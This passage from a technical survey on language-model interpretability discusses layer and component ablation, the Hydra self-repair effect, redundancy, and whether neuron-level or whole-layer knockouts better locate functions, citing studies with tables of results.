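or about 0.6 percent. Many changes will be harmless, such as a synonym, but each one becomes part of the text from which the model continues. With likelihood scoring the model never continues from its own mistakes, and a weakened preference for the right option still counts as correct. This may also reconcile Song and colleagues' result with that of Csordás and colleagues. A late layer may pass little information directly to future positions, but it helps choose the current token, and in generated text that token becomes input for everything that follows.

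The effect of removing a layer also depends on the task. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage, removing early layers from Llama-3.1-8B lowered accuracy by up to 0.3 (on a scale from 0 to 1), while removing middle and late layers had a negligible effect or helped slightly. On MathQA, which consists of multiple-choice maths problems, the largest drop was only 0.06, but removing middle layers also hurt accuracy. On GSM8K, where Qwen3-8B had to generate its reasoning, removing any one of several layers, including 6, 23 and 35, caused large drops, the worst exceeding 0.5.

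The prompt can also change how much removing each layer hurts performance. Song and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on science questions with and without supporting evidence in the prompt. The evidence made the model more robust to layer removal, especially in the middle and deeper layers. A model that can read the relevant fact in its prompt may depend less on layers that help it recall the fact.

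### Removing several layers

Skipping several layers together can have a large effect even when skipping each one alone has a small effect. In Zhang, Bengio and Singer's 152-layer image network, re-initialising one block raised the error rate by 0.7 percentage points on average, but training the network without any of those blocks raised it by 9.8 points, from 31.7 to 41.5 percent. When only one block was re-initialised, the others were still there to keep the network working.

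In language models, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, removed whole blocks of adjacent layers. To choose a block of n layers, they looked for the place where the stream changed direction least, measuring the angle between the stream entering the block and the one leaving it:

d = (1/π) arccos( x · y / (|x| |y|) )

where x and y are the two streams at the last token. The distance is 0 if they point in the same direction and 0.5 if they are at right angles. The smallest distances were usually in the deeper layers, though blocks that included the last layer had some of the largest.

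After removing a block, they usually "healed" the model with a small amount of further training, but they also reported results without it. MMLU accuracy stayed nearly flat as they removed more layers, then fell abruptly to the level of random guessing. This drop came after they removed about 45 to 55 percent of layers in Llama 2 models, 35 percent in Mistral 7B, 25 percent in Phi-2 and 20 percent in the first Qwen models. Healing improved accuracy only modestly and moved the point of collapse slightly, so the original weights already had most of this tolerance.

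Healing had a much larger effect on loss. Without it, loss on ordinary text jumped at roughly the same point as MMLU accuracy collapsed, but after healing, loss rose slowly and smoothly, even where the healed models' MMLU accuracy fell to chance. On GSM8K, removing any number of layers reduced performance. The same pruned model could therefore look nearly intact, slightly worse or severely damaged, depending on the measure.

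Sun and colleagues found that larger models did not tolerate losing a larger share of their layers. Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters showed similar curves of performance against the percentage of layers skipped. The researchers also trained Llama 2 7B on a set of science questions after skipping layers, which helped when fewer than 30 percent of layers were missing and hurt when more were.

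The spacing of the missing layers can matter as much as their number. Goel, Garrepalli and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs*, tested this in the 32-layer LLaDA-8B. LLaDA is a diffusion language model, which refines a whole stretch of text over several passes instead of writing from left to right. The researchers skipped the layers that changed the direction of the stream least, either with or without a rule against skipping two neighbours. For comparison, they also skipped evenly spaced layers and random layers. The table shows the percentage of the intact model's score that remained on GSM8K and on HumanEval, a set of programming tasks.

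| Layers skipped | Benchmark | Top-ranked, no neighbours | Top-ranked, neighbours allowed | Evenly spaced | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | GSM8K | 94% | 95% | 87% | 77% |
| 6 | HumanEval | 83% | 70% | 55% | 36% |
| 8 | GSM8K | 94% | 40% | 71% | 62% |
| 8 | HumanEval | 60% | 8% | 30% | 21% |

When eight layers were removed, allowing adjacent layers to be chosen reduced the retained GSM8K score from 94 to 40 percent, which was worse than removing layers at random. When six were removed, allowing adjacent layers made no difference on GSM8K, and the set that included them did better than evenly spaced or random layers on both benchmarks. Removing adjacent layers can therefore do far more damage than removing scattered ones, but it doesn't always, and it also matters which layers are removed. Gromov and colleagues' results support this, since they removed close to half of Llama 2 70B's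 layers as a single block before its MMLU accuracy collapsed.

Skipping adjacent layers removes as many contributions from the final stream as skipping the same number of scattered layers. Scattered skips leave working layers in between, which can respond to one small gap before the next appears, whereas after an adjacent skip the next working layer receives the whole gap at once. That gap may still be small if the missing layers would hardly have changed the stream, as in the blocks that Gromov and colleagues chose.

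Models trained to predict the next token can lose accuracy much faster than LLaDA as layers are removed. Goel and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a next-token model with 28 layers. Its GSM8K accuracy fell from 0.62 to 0.51 with two layers removed, 0.26 with four and 0.04 with six. LLaDA's accuracy fell only from 0.79 to 0.74 with six removed. Goel and colleagues attribute the difference to the training objective, but they tested only one large diffusion model trained from scratch, and it differs from Qwen in other ways too.

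Researchers can also remove one type of part from a stretch of layers and leave the rest. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) did this in Falcon-H1, a hybrid model that combines attention with state-space parts, which carry a running summary of the text from one token to the next. Removing the state-space parts from the first third of the layers lowered MMLU accuracy from 0.568 to 0.255, close to guessing, while removing them from the last third lowered it only to 0.538. Removing attention from the middle third reduced GSM8K accuracy from 0.400 to zero. The model may do its arithmetic there, or it may have lost the ability to produce a long, coherent solution of any kind.

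### What a depth profile supports

A layer's position can affect its profile even if every layer does equally important work, because later layers react to the altered stream. Skipping layer k changes the final stream by

−u_k + Σ (ū_l − u_l), summed over all layers l after k

The first term is the removed layer's missing contribution, and the sum is the resulting change in the later layers' outputs. The sum covers many layers when an early layer is removed, and none when the last layer is removed.

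Suppose a model has 32 layers that each contribute a vector of length 1, and every layer after a skipped one enlarges the resulting error by 5 percent. Skipping the last layer leaves an error of 1, skipping layer 16 leaves 1.05¹⁶ ≈ 2.2, and skipping the first leaves 1.05³¹ ≈ 4.5. The error is smaller for deeper layers even though all layers contribute vectors of the same length. If each later layer instead shrinks the error by 5 percent, as could happen through self-repair, skipping the first layer leaves an error of only 0.2, and the error is larger for deeper layers. A plot of error against the depth of the skipped layer therefore reflects both what that layer contributes and how later layers change the error.

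A peak in damage doesn't show where a function is located, and the first layer is the clearest example. If a researcher skips it and the model can no longer add numbers, this shows that addition depends on the first layer. But the model will also lose grammar, geography and nearly everything else, because all later layers need the first layer's output. In Song and colleagues' tests on Llama-3.1-8B, removing layers near the start harmed performance on commonsense questions, and it lowered accuracy by up to 0.8 on a task that required the model to find the value paired with a given key. These results give no more reason to locate retrieval in those layers than to locate common sense there.

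A low, flat stretch supports only the conclusion that the model can still do the task, by the chosen measure, after losing any one of those layers. It doesn't show that the model could lose them all at once, or that they do nothing when the model is intact.

The effect of removing a layer can depend on how a model was trained, so a result from one model may not apply to another with the same number and type of layers. Song and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-8B with a version further trained on the outputs of a stronger reasoning model. On GSM8K, the retrained version was slightly more robust to losing deep layers, though it still depended heavily on early and middle ones. In image classifiers, *How Do Training Methods Influence the Utilization of Vision Models?* found that changing only the training method strongly affected which layers were critical when their weights were randomised.

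Locating a function also takes evidence beyond layer removal. Lad and colleagues propose that language models work in four stages: combining neighbouring tokens into words and names, building up features of the text, turning these into candidate predictions, and sharpening the final choice. Their layer-skipping results suggested that the first and last layers differ from the middle ones, but they relied on other measurements to identify what each stage does. Attention heads in early layers attend mostly to nearby tokens, and a simple classifier can best tell from the middle layers whether a word such as "bank" has the same meaning in two sentences. The researchers describe the boundaries between stages as approximate, and several stages may overlap in one layer.

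The middle layers look dispensable in many tests of next-token prediction, but Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, argue that they are central to abstract reasoning. They gave Qwen3 models sequences that followed the same pattern with different words, such as "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil". A classifier trained to recognise patterns from what a layer adds to the stream transferred best to new words in the middle layers, where individual words were harder to identify. Removing middle-layer parts that combined information from several sources also harmed reasoning more than removing random parts or parts from other regions. A range of layers can therefore tolerate the skipping of a single layer on ordinary text and still contain parts that reasoning depends on. However, the researchers selected those parts because they combined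 information, so the result doesn't show that an average middle layer matters more than an average outer one.

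## Why can a layer that matters look dispensable?

A layer can contribute to the answer in every ordinary run, yet knocking it out can do almost no damage if the rest of the model makes up for the loss. The result shows that the model can manage without the layer, but it is a false negative for a researcher who wants to know what the model normally uses. Middle layers often look robust when skipped one at a time, so most depth profiles should be read with this possibility in mind. To detect false negatives, researchers need a measure of importance that doesn't depend on how later layers react.

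### Reading a direct effect off the output

The direct effect is such a measure. It is the change an ablation would cause in the output if every other part kept its activation from the intact run:

DE = Y(x | do(A = a', all other parts fixed)) − Y(x)

Researchers can calculate it without rerunning the model because the final stream is a sum. The logit of token i is

logit_i = (1/σ) Σ c · w_i

The sum runs over the vectors c that the embedding and each attention part and MLP added to the stream at the last position. The vector w_i comes from the unembedding matrix (including any learned scale factors), and σ is the divisor in the final normalisation. One layer's direct contribution is its own term, c · w_i / σ. If researchers hold σ at its intact value, replacing c with a' changes the logit by

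DE = (a' − c) · w_i / σ

Suppose c · w_i is 4 and σ is also 4. The layer then contributes 1.0 logit, and zero ablation has a direct effect of −1.0. Resampling gives nearly the same result unless the value from the other prompt also promotes token i. Only a component that writes to the last position can have a direct effect on the prediction there, because information from other positions has to pass through a later attention head to reach it.

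McGrath and colleagues found that, for most prompts and layers, the total effect of knocking out a layer was smaller than the layer's direct effect. One might expect the total effect to be at least as large, because a knockout removes the layer's direct contribution and may also disrupt later layers.

### The Hydra effect

They studied a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family on 1,209 factual prompts. They ablated each attention and MLP layer in turn by replacing its output with outputs from 15 other prompts. Before and after each ablation, they measured how much each later layer contributed directly to the logit of the intact model's top token. Results varied considerably between replacements, but on average the ablated layer's own contribution fell to about zero, as intended.

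In one example, they knocked out attention layer 18, which had strongly promoted the answer. Attention layer 20 then contributed much more than before, while the other attention layers hardly changed. The researchers named this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads when someone cut one off. Several late MLPs that normally lower the logit of the top token also lowered it less after the knockout.

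To measure the whole response, the researchers added up the changes in direct contribution over all later layers:

compensation = Σ (direct contribution after ablation − direct contribution before)

The total effect is roughly the direct effect plus this compensation, apart from changes in normalisation. At middle layers, later attention layers and MLPs together restored about 70 percent of the lost logit. For example, if a layer contributes 1.0 logit, later attention might add 0.4 after a knockout and late MLPs might subtract 0.3 less than usual. The total effect is then

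−1.0 + 0.4 + 0.3 = −0.3

A researcher who looked only at the total effect would underestimate the layer's direct contribution by more than a factor of three.

The relationship was strongest at layer 23 of 32, where compensation explained 92 percent of the variance in the downstream change. This figure measures how consistent the response was across prompts, not how much of the logit it restored. Almost all of the response at layer 23 came from MLPs that suppressed the answer less, whereas attention contributed more after knockouts in earlier layers. At every layer past 13, compensation was incomplete on average, so knockouts still had some effect.

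The pattern was much weaker at both ends of the model. Early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect, because they affect the output through later layers. The last layers had few layers after them that could compensate.

Self-repair can arise without dropout, since it appeared in a Chinchilla model trained without any. Researchers who had earlier found backup heads in GPT-2 small suspected that dropout was the cause. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training updates sometimes break parts of a network, which would favor robustness as dropout does, but they didn't test this.

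### Self-repair, erasure and redundancy

A small total effect can arise in several ways, and the later parts need not have taken over anything. McGrath and colleagues illustrate two of them with a toy model in which an early part outputs x, a later part outputs f, and the final output is

y = x + f(x, u)

Here u is the input, and x normally equals u. In erasure, f = −x, so the later part cancels whatever the early part produces. In self-repair, f is 0 when x equals u and u otherwise. Plain redundancy needs a different equation, such as y = max(x₁, x₂), where both parts always output u. The table shows what happens when u is 1 and a researcher sets x, or x₁, to zero.

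| Pattern | Intact run | After the knockout | Direct effect | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | x = 1, f = −1, y = 0 | x = 0, f = 0, y = 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Self-repair | x = 1, f = 0, y = 1 | x = 0, f = 1, y = 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Redundancy | x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1, y = 1 | x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1, y = 1 | 0 | 0 |

In self-repair, another part of the model changes what it does when the layer is ablated. In redundancy, another part was already doing the same job and keeps doing it. In erasure, the layer's signal never reached the output, so removing it makes no difference.

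Erasure is usually partial in real models. Rushing and Nanda describe an early part that adds x to a logit and a later part that responds by subtracting 0.7x. Zeroing the early part also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. They call this "anti-erasure" and count the remaining 0.7x as self-repair. The 0.3x drop accurately measures the early part's net contribution to the intact model's answer, but it understates how much the early part itself wrote.

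Redundancy is harder to detect because the direct effect can also be zero. In the table's example, knocking out either part alone leaves y at 1, and only knocking out both lowers it to 0. The total effects of the two single knockouts therefore sum to 0, while the joint effect is −1.

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) calls this arrangement, in which either part is enough, an OR gate. The paper proves that knocking out single connections cannot recover a complete OR gate, but that the reverse experiment can. The reverse experiment starts from a run on an altered prompt, in which both parts carry the wrong value, and restores one part's normal activation at a time. Restoring either part brings back the answer, so both show up as important. This method misses AND gates, where the answer requires both parts, so restoring only one does not bring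 it back. The paper therefore combines the two methods.

Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, measured collective redundancy in ten small transformers trained to sort numbers. He selected heads that looked important by the size of their gradients but not in single knockouts. Removing one of them lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, while removing them together lowered it by 43.8 points. The models had only three or four such heads on average, so the single losses add up to only about 10 points. The effect varied greatly between models. In one, the joint loss was 14 points, compared with 9 for an average single knockout. In another, the joint loss was 73 points, although the single knockouts had no measurable effect.

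### Where self-repair comes from

McGrath and colleagues ablated whole layers on one kind of prompt. Rushing and Nanda tested whether self-repair also occurs for single heads on ordinary text. They resampled heads in Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama models, using a million tokens for most of them, and defined

self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head contributes 0.5 to the correct token's logit and removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is the difference, 0.3. Self-repair followed the removal of many heads in later layers, including heads in the last layer. It was usually incomplete and varied widely between tokens. Sometimes the model overcorrected, and removing a helpful head raised the logit. For some heads, the direct effect on a token hardly predicted the effect of removing the head.

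Part of this repair comes from rescaling by the final normalisation and requires no response from any head or MLP. For a head with no heads or MLPs after it, Rushing and Nanda derive

Δlogit = (S/S' − 1) · logit + (S/S') · ΔDE

where S and S' are the divisors before and after the ablation. Suppose the correct token's logit is 10, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and S/S' is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.20 − 0.51 = −0.31, so a 2 percent change in the divisor hides more than a third of the head's contribution. On the tokens where heads had the largest direct effects, normalisation offset about 30 percent of the direct effect on average. Rushing and Nanda regard this as a rough indication, partly because they had to cap extreme values.

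They traced another part to a few neurons that suppress the answer less after a knockout. In Llama-7B, the most active of these neurons offset at least 10 percent of one head's direct effect in over 40 percent of the cases they examined. Different neurons were responsible on different prompts. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16 percent of the tokens. Many other neurons also changed slightly, some in each direction, and most of those changes cancelled out.

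Attention heads can suppress answers too. In GPT-2 small, three "name mover" heads copy the correct name to the output in the IOI task, while two later heads attend to the predicted name and lower its logit. When researchers ablate the name movers, the two later heads have less to suppress, which accounts for 39 percent of the self-repair according to *Copy Suppression* (2023). Backup heads compensate differently, by copying the name themselves.

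Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured all these sources together on IOI prompts. They zeroed the heads that retrieve the correct name and split the repair into weaker suppression, the net response of all other heads and MLPs, and normalisation. When they zeroed ten such heads in GPT-2 XL, the rest of the model restored 0.97 logits: 0.32 from weaker suppression, 0.51 from other heads and MLPs, and 0.14 from normalisation.

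Repair was less effective in larger Pythia models. After losing heads that contributed 0.5 logits in total, the 410-million-parameter model restored about 0.55, slightly more than it had lost, while the 12-billion-parameter model restored only about 0.12. One reason is that the larger model suppressed the answer less to begin with, so it had less suppression to release. Single knockouts may therefore miss more of a component's effect in the small models that researchers often study. Size isn't the only factor, though, since the 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model restored 70 percent after losing whole layers on a different task.

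Why models have spare capacity remains unclear. Rushing and Nanda suggest that many heads can do the same job, and the first to do it also writes a signal that the job is done. Knocking out that head would remove the signal, so a later head would do the job instead. In support, they fed the backup heads the stream that normally reaches the name movers, and the backup heads began to copy names. However, they also observed that models don't seem to make up for the loss of some common types of head, such as those that attend to the previous token.

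### Is self-repair a product of the replacement?

Rushing and Nanda raise the possibility that self-repair is partly a side effect of putting the model in an abnormal state. They first assumed that the repair was purposeful, then found that normalisation explained some of it. Zeroing one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M could raise the correct token's logit even where the head had been increasing it.

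Ahmad and colleagues argue that a knockout doesn't trigger a special response at all. In their account, later parts already oppose the signal in the intact model, and the knockout merely reveals what happens when that signal is weaker. They tested this on their true/false task by varying the dose from +1 (normal signal) through 0 (no signal) to −1 (reversed signal). A part that switches on only after a loss should stay flat and then jump. Instead, the contribution of most later parts followed a straight line:

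contribution = b + γ · dose

If b is 0.1 and γ is −0.5, the part contributes −0.4 normally, 0.1 when the signal is removed and 0.6 when it is reversed. Removing the signal produces 0.5 of apparent repair and reversing it produces 1.0, although the part follows the same rule throughout. With resampling, the measured repair therefore depends on which replacement is drawn.

Of 81 later units and directions tested in four models, 68 had a clear slope, which was negative for 52 of them. Lines fitted to three doses predicted intermediate doses well, but the response levelled off beyond the normal range, where zero ablation can fall. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten IOI heads that could be tested followed the same pattern, all with negative slopes. A backup head with a negative slope can still support the answer in normal runs. For example, with b at 1.1 and γ at −0.5, a head would contribute 0.6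 normally and 1.1 when the signal is gone.

The evidence is too narrow to show that all self-repair works this way, but it undermines the idea that the model detects damage. Normalisation also seems to be a minor factor sometimes, since it explained at most 4.5 percent of the responses Ahmad and colleagues checked. This doesn't contradict Rushing and Nanda's figure of 30 percent, because the two figures come from different tasks, units and measures.

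The choice of replacement can change the amount of self-repair, but other results show that the disturbance it causes doesn't account for the whole effect. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* used size-matched perturbations in a hybrid vision model to show that compensation depended on what the ablated block had computed. Gupta and colleagues found compensation without replacing any activations. They rounded the weights of ten retrieval heads in Pythia-410M to 4 bits with a deliberately crude method. The heads stayed active, but their direct contribution fell by 1.70 logits, while the output fell by only 0.54.

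### How to expose a hidden contribution

Of the remedies, measuring direct effects takes the least compute, since it needs only one ordinary run. A layer with a large direct effect and a small total effect is probably a case of self-repair or erasure. But this measurement misses layers that work through later ones, as most early layers do, and it can also miss redundancy.

Researchers can also ablate one part while freezing later parts at their intact activations. Freezing all the later parts, including the normalisation, gives the direct effect. Freezing only the suspected backups shows how much their response protected the output. Gupta and colleagues did this at the answer position, after removing heads that contributed about 0.8 logits. The table shows the drop, in logits, in the correct name's lead over the other name.

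| Pythia model | Direct contribution removed | Fall with nothing frozen | Fall with backup heads frozen | Fall with backup and suppression heads frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | −0.13 | 0.82 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

In the 410-million-parameter model, the knockout appeared harmless until the researchers froze both groups of heads. Nearly all of the lost contribution then showed up in the output, so the earlier result was a clear false negative. In the 2.8-billion-parameter model, the loss with both groups frozen was twice the contribution removed, so freezing did more than cancel the repair. This is a weakness of the method, because frozen outputs come from the intact run and may conflict with the altered stream around them.

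The most direct test for redundancy is joint ablation, which removes the suspected backups along with the original part. It is hard to know which parts to remove together, because even GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads, and a backup may consist of more than one head. *Conditional Co-Ablation* narrows the search to heads that matter more once a known set has been removed. The paper proves that measurements of single parts in the intact model can't always distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant part.

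In GPT-2 small, removing the three name movers lowered the correct name's lead only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the combined direct contribution of eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. With the name movers removed first, the method ranked a true backup above another head 94 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for the best method that used only the intact model. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage reduced this to 40 percent, no better than guessing. The backups therefore became important because the name movers in particular were missing, not because of damage in general.

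A search can also fail to find any backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) looked for the circuits that four models use to process animacy, the distinction between living and non-living things. It then removed each model's circuit, searched again with the same method, and found no compact replacement that performed well. The paper notes that the search could have missed a backup spread over many more connections.

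## Do whole-layer or unit-level knockouts locate a function better?

A knockout locates a function well if it harms that function and little else. Knocking out a whole layer usually harms other functions too, because a layer contributes to many of them. A single unit may carry only a small share of a function, so knocking it out often harms the function too little. Groups of units are often better targets than either, but researchers have to find the right group.

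Suppose an MLP layer has 1,000 neurons and supports ten functions. Each function has its own 100 neurons, which each add 0.01 to a total, and the function works as long as that total is above 0.5. Removing one neuron lowers one total to 0.99, and all ten functions still work. Removing the whole layer stops all ten. Removing 100 random neurons takes about ten from each group, which leaves every total near 0.9 and every function working. Removing one function's 100 neurons stops only that function.

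In real models, groups of units can overlap, and nobody knows in advance which units belong together. But specific groups do exist. For example, Bair and colleagues' five arithmetic heads mattered far more for maths problems than for general benchmarks.

### Coarse and fine circuits for six tasks

Li and Subramani compared coarse parts (single attention heads and whole MLP layers) with fine parts (single MLP neurons) on the same tasks. Each model had between 234 and 1,188 coarse parts and between 229,376 and 350,208 fine parts. They used five models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters and six tasks: two-digit addition, Boolean logic, IOI, questions about the colours of objects in a passage, and an easy and a hard set of science exam questions.

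Testing every neuron separately would take too long, so they estimated each part's importance by attribution. They paired each prompt with an altered one that has a different answer and computed, for each part,

score = (activation on the altered prompt − activation on the original) × gradient

The gradient is the rate at which the log-probability of the correct answer changes with the activation. If the altered prompt lowers an activation by 2, and each increase of 1 in that activation adds 0.3 to the log-probability, the score is −2 × 0.3 = −0.6. They used two versions of this method. EAP-IG averages the gradient over five points between the two prompts, while RelP calculates it by modified rules.

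Li and Subramani used 1,000 prompts per task. Each prompt's circuit was the 10 percent of parts with the highest scores, and the task circuit was every part that appeared in at least half of the prompt circuits. They then zeroed each task circuit and measured accuracy on 200 other prompts. They measured necessity, which compares the damage with that from zeroing a matched random set, and two other properties.

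Reuse is the share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the task circuit, averaged over prompts. It is high if the model relies on the same parts every time. The specificity gap shows whether a task suffers more from losing its own circuit than from losing another task's:

specificity gap = (drop on task A with A's circuit ablated) − (mean drop on task A with another task's circuit ablated)

If knocking out addition's own circuit lowers performance on addition by 60 points, and knocking out one of the other five circuits lowers it by 40 points on average, the gap is 20 points.

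| Parts | Attribution | Median reuse | Necessity, zero / mean ablation | Specificity gap in points, zero / mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP layers | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 / 0.59 | 0.7 / 1.6 |
| Heads and MLP layers | RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 / 0.14 | 5.4 / 6.9 |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 / 0.49 | 29.4 / 36.1 |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 / 0.45 | 26.8 / 30.7 |

The coarse circuits recurred across prompts but hardly distinguished tasks. The neuron circuits distinguished tasks well but covered only a small part of what the model used on any one prompt. IOI was an exception, since removing its neuron circuit left IOI accuracy unchanged.

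Li and Subramani repeated the experiment with mean ablation, replacing each part's activation with its average at each token position over the altered prompts. The accuracy drops under zero and mean ablation correlated at 0.97 for coarse circuits and 0.80 to 0.86 for neuron circuits. The contrast between coarse and fine parts therefore doesn't depend on using zeros.

The coarse addition circuits contained nearly all of each model's MLP layers. Gemma 2 2B has 26 MLP layers, and EAP-IG put an average of 23.7 of them into the 24-part circuit for an addition prompt. Any two sets of 24 MLP layers from this model must share at least 22, so circuits this large could hardly differ between tasks. In Llama-3.2-3B, the average addition circuit contained all 28 MLP layers. Ablating such a circuit removes most of the model's MLP computation, and few abilities would survive that. The gap of 0.7 points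 is therefore weak evidence about the effect of removing a single MLP layer.

RelP selected fewer MLP layers, but knocking out its coarse circuits did little more harm than knocking out matched random sets, so there was little room for a specificity gap. The average gap of 5.4 points came almost entirely from the two Gemma models, where it was 13.1 and 13.7 points. In the other three models, it was between −1.0 and 1.1 points.

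The attribution method also strongly affected which parts ended up in a circuit. Li and Subramani measured overlap as the number of parts in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. Coarse EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56, whereas the EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an overlap of only 0.23. Which parts are identified as "the addition circuit" may therefore depend more on the attribution method than on the task.

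To look for task-specific parts, Li and Subramani compared pairs of coarse circuits, this time counting only parts that appeared in every prompt's circuit. They separately ablated the parts that both tasks shared and those that only one task used. Only addition had exclusive parts that were clearly specific to it. Ablating them removed 95 percent of the model's accuracy on addition, compared with 25 percent on the other tasks. For each of the remaining tasks, ablating the exclusive parts harmed other tasks about as much as the task itself, or more.

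In Llama-3.2-3B, 14 MLP layers and three heads belonged to the EAP-IG circuits of all six tasks. One of the heads gave 7.9 times as much attention to the start token as to the body of the prompt, so it probably serves as an attention sink. The other two attended to whichever tokens mattered for the task. Parts like these can be necessary for addition without explaining how the model adds.

### Neurons that specialise by domain

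In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) found clear specialisation among neurons in six larger models, with 24 to 123 billion parameters. They used 46 tasks from four domains: language (8 tasks), formal reasoning (20), physical reasoning (9) and social reasoning (9). The domains correspond to abilities that different networks support in the human brain.

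They scored MLP neurons by attribution and selected the top 0.1 percent for each task, between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons depending on the model. They then knocked out one task's neurons while the model performed another. This was counterfactual ablation, because the replacement values came from the second task's partner prompts, which have different answers.

Accuracy fell by 25.9 points on average when the two tasks belonged to the same domain and by 2.5 points when they did not. Neurons from another domain are a demanding control because the same method selected them as important and the sets are the same size. Language neurons were the most specific. Knocking them out caused grammatical errors but left the models' reasoning largely intact, whereas knocking out physical-reasoning neurons led to wrong conclusions in well-formed sentences.

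The average of 25.9 points is weighted heavily toward formal reasoning. That domain's 20 tasks form 380 of the 580 ordered same-domain pairs, and some of the tasks are closely related, such as the same kind of addition problem written in digits and in words. If each domain counts equally, the average is 19.1 points.

Han and colleagues preferred counterfactual ablation because zeros can push activations off-distribution, but they also tried zero and mean ablation in Qwen2.5-32B. Each cell in the table lists the average drop in points on other tasks in the same domain, followed by the drop on tasks in other domains.

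| Domain of the neurons | Six models, counterfactual | Qwen2.5-32B, counterfactual | Qwen2.5-32B, mean | Qwen2.5-32B, zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 / 0.5 | 19.6 / 0.4 | 6.2 / 0.6 | 8.5 / 0.7 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 / 3.0 | 32.9 / 2.7 | 8.0 / 0.6 | 6.2 / 0.7 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 / 4.1 | 14.9 / 3.6 | 1.8 / 0.6 | 3.7 / 0.6 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 / 2.0 | 5.6 / 1.5 | 1.9 / 0.6 | 1.5 / 0.6 |

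The drop was larger within the domain under every replacement, so the specialisation doesn't depend on which replacement is used, although the size of the drop does. Counterfactual values supply evidence for a wrong answer, and they did between 2.3 and 8.3 times as much same-domain damage as zeros or means. The headline figure therefore overstates what the models lose when these neurons only stop carrying information. Zeros did more same-domain damage than means in two domains and less in the other two, which suggests that off-distribution effects from zeros played only a small part. The evidence is weakest for social reasoning, where the six-model difference fell just short of statistical significance.

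Most of the selected neurons for all four domains were in the same middle-to-late layers, though language neurons also appeared in early ones. Within these shared layers, the neurons selected for each domain were largely different. Skipping one of these layers would remove neurons for several domains at once, so measuring the damage from skipping each layer could not reveal this specialisation.

The specialisation also seems to depend on ability. In GPT-2, which can't do the reasoning tasks, language was separate from everything else, but the three kinds of reasoning were not separate from each other. This makes it less likely that the pattern comes only from vocabulary differences between the domains.

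### Why the two studies differ in emphasis

The studies' results on specificity are more alike than their conclusions suggest. Li and Subramani also found that knocking out a task's neuron circuit harmed that task far more than others. The circuits barely overlapped, except between the two sets of science questions, which Han and colleagues would probably count as tasks from one domain.

The disagreement is mostly about consistency, which only Li and Subramani measured. They required a neuron to appear in at least half of the prompt circuits, while Han and colleagues selected neurons by their total scores across all of a task's prompts. Suppose that, over 100 prompts, one neuron scores 5 on ten prompts and 0 on the rest, while another scores 0.4 on every prompt. Their totals are 50 and 40, so Han and colleagues' method would rank the first neuron higher. Li and Subramani's method would exclude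 it because it does nothing on most prompts. A model may use a partly different set of arithmetic neurons for each addition problem, in which case both results would be correct.

The number of neurons removed also affects how specific a knockout looks. Han and colleagues varied it in Qwen2.5-32B, again with counterfactual values.

| Share of neurons selected | Same-domain drop | Other-domain drop | Ratio | Difference |
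|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 15.0 | 1.2 | 12.9 | 13.8 |
| 0.1% | 18.3 | 2.0 | 9.0 | 16.3 |
| 1% | 29.0 | 6.2 | 4.7 | 22.8 |
| 5% | 43.0 | 16.6 | 2.6 | 26.4 |

As the set grows, the ratio between the two drops falls but their difference rises. Small sets therefore look more specific to a researcher who reports ratios and less specific to one who reports differences, as Li and Subramani do. Reporting both drops is safer.

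Circuit size also complicates Li and Subramani's comparison of coarse and fine parts. In Gemma 2 2B, the average neuron circuit under EAP-IG contained 2,242 of the model's 239,616 neurons, or less than 1 percent, whereas a coarse circuit could include nearly every MLP layer and so nearly every neuron. Knocking out the neuron circuits harmed performance on their own tasks almost as much, so the smaller intervention was better targeted. But the experiment changes both the size of the parts and the total amount removed, so we can't tell how much each contributes to the gain in specificity.

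Model size may also matter. Li and Subramani suggest that larger models could have enough capacity for circuits that are both consistent within a task and distinct between tasks. Han and colleagues used much larger models, but they measured neither consistency across prompts nor the effect of removing coarse parts, so their results don't settle this.

### The dispute over a language network

Apart from the size of the target, the way researchers select units can also mislead. In *The LLM Language Network* (2024), AlKhamissi and colleagues adapted a method from neuroscience for finding language areas in the brain. They compared each unit's activation on sentences with its activation on lists of non-words and selected the units that differed most significantly. Zeroing these units significantly impaired the models on language tasks, and the units' activations predicted brain data better than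 those of random units. The researchers concluded that the selected units form a language network. Kryvosheieva and colleagues later used a similar contrast to select their grammar units.

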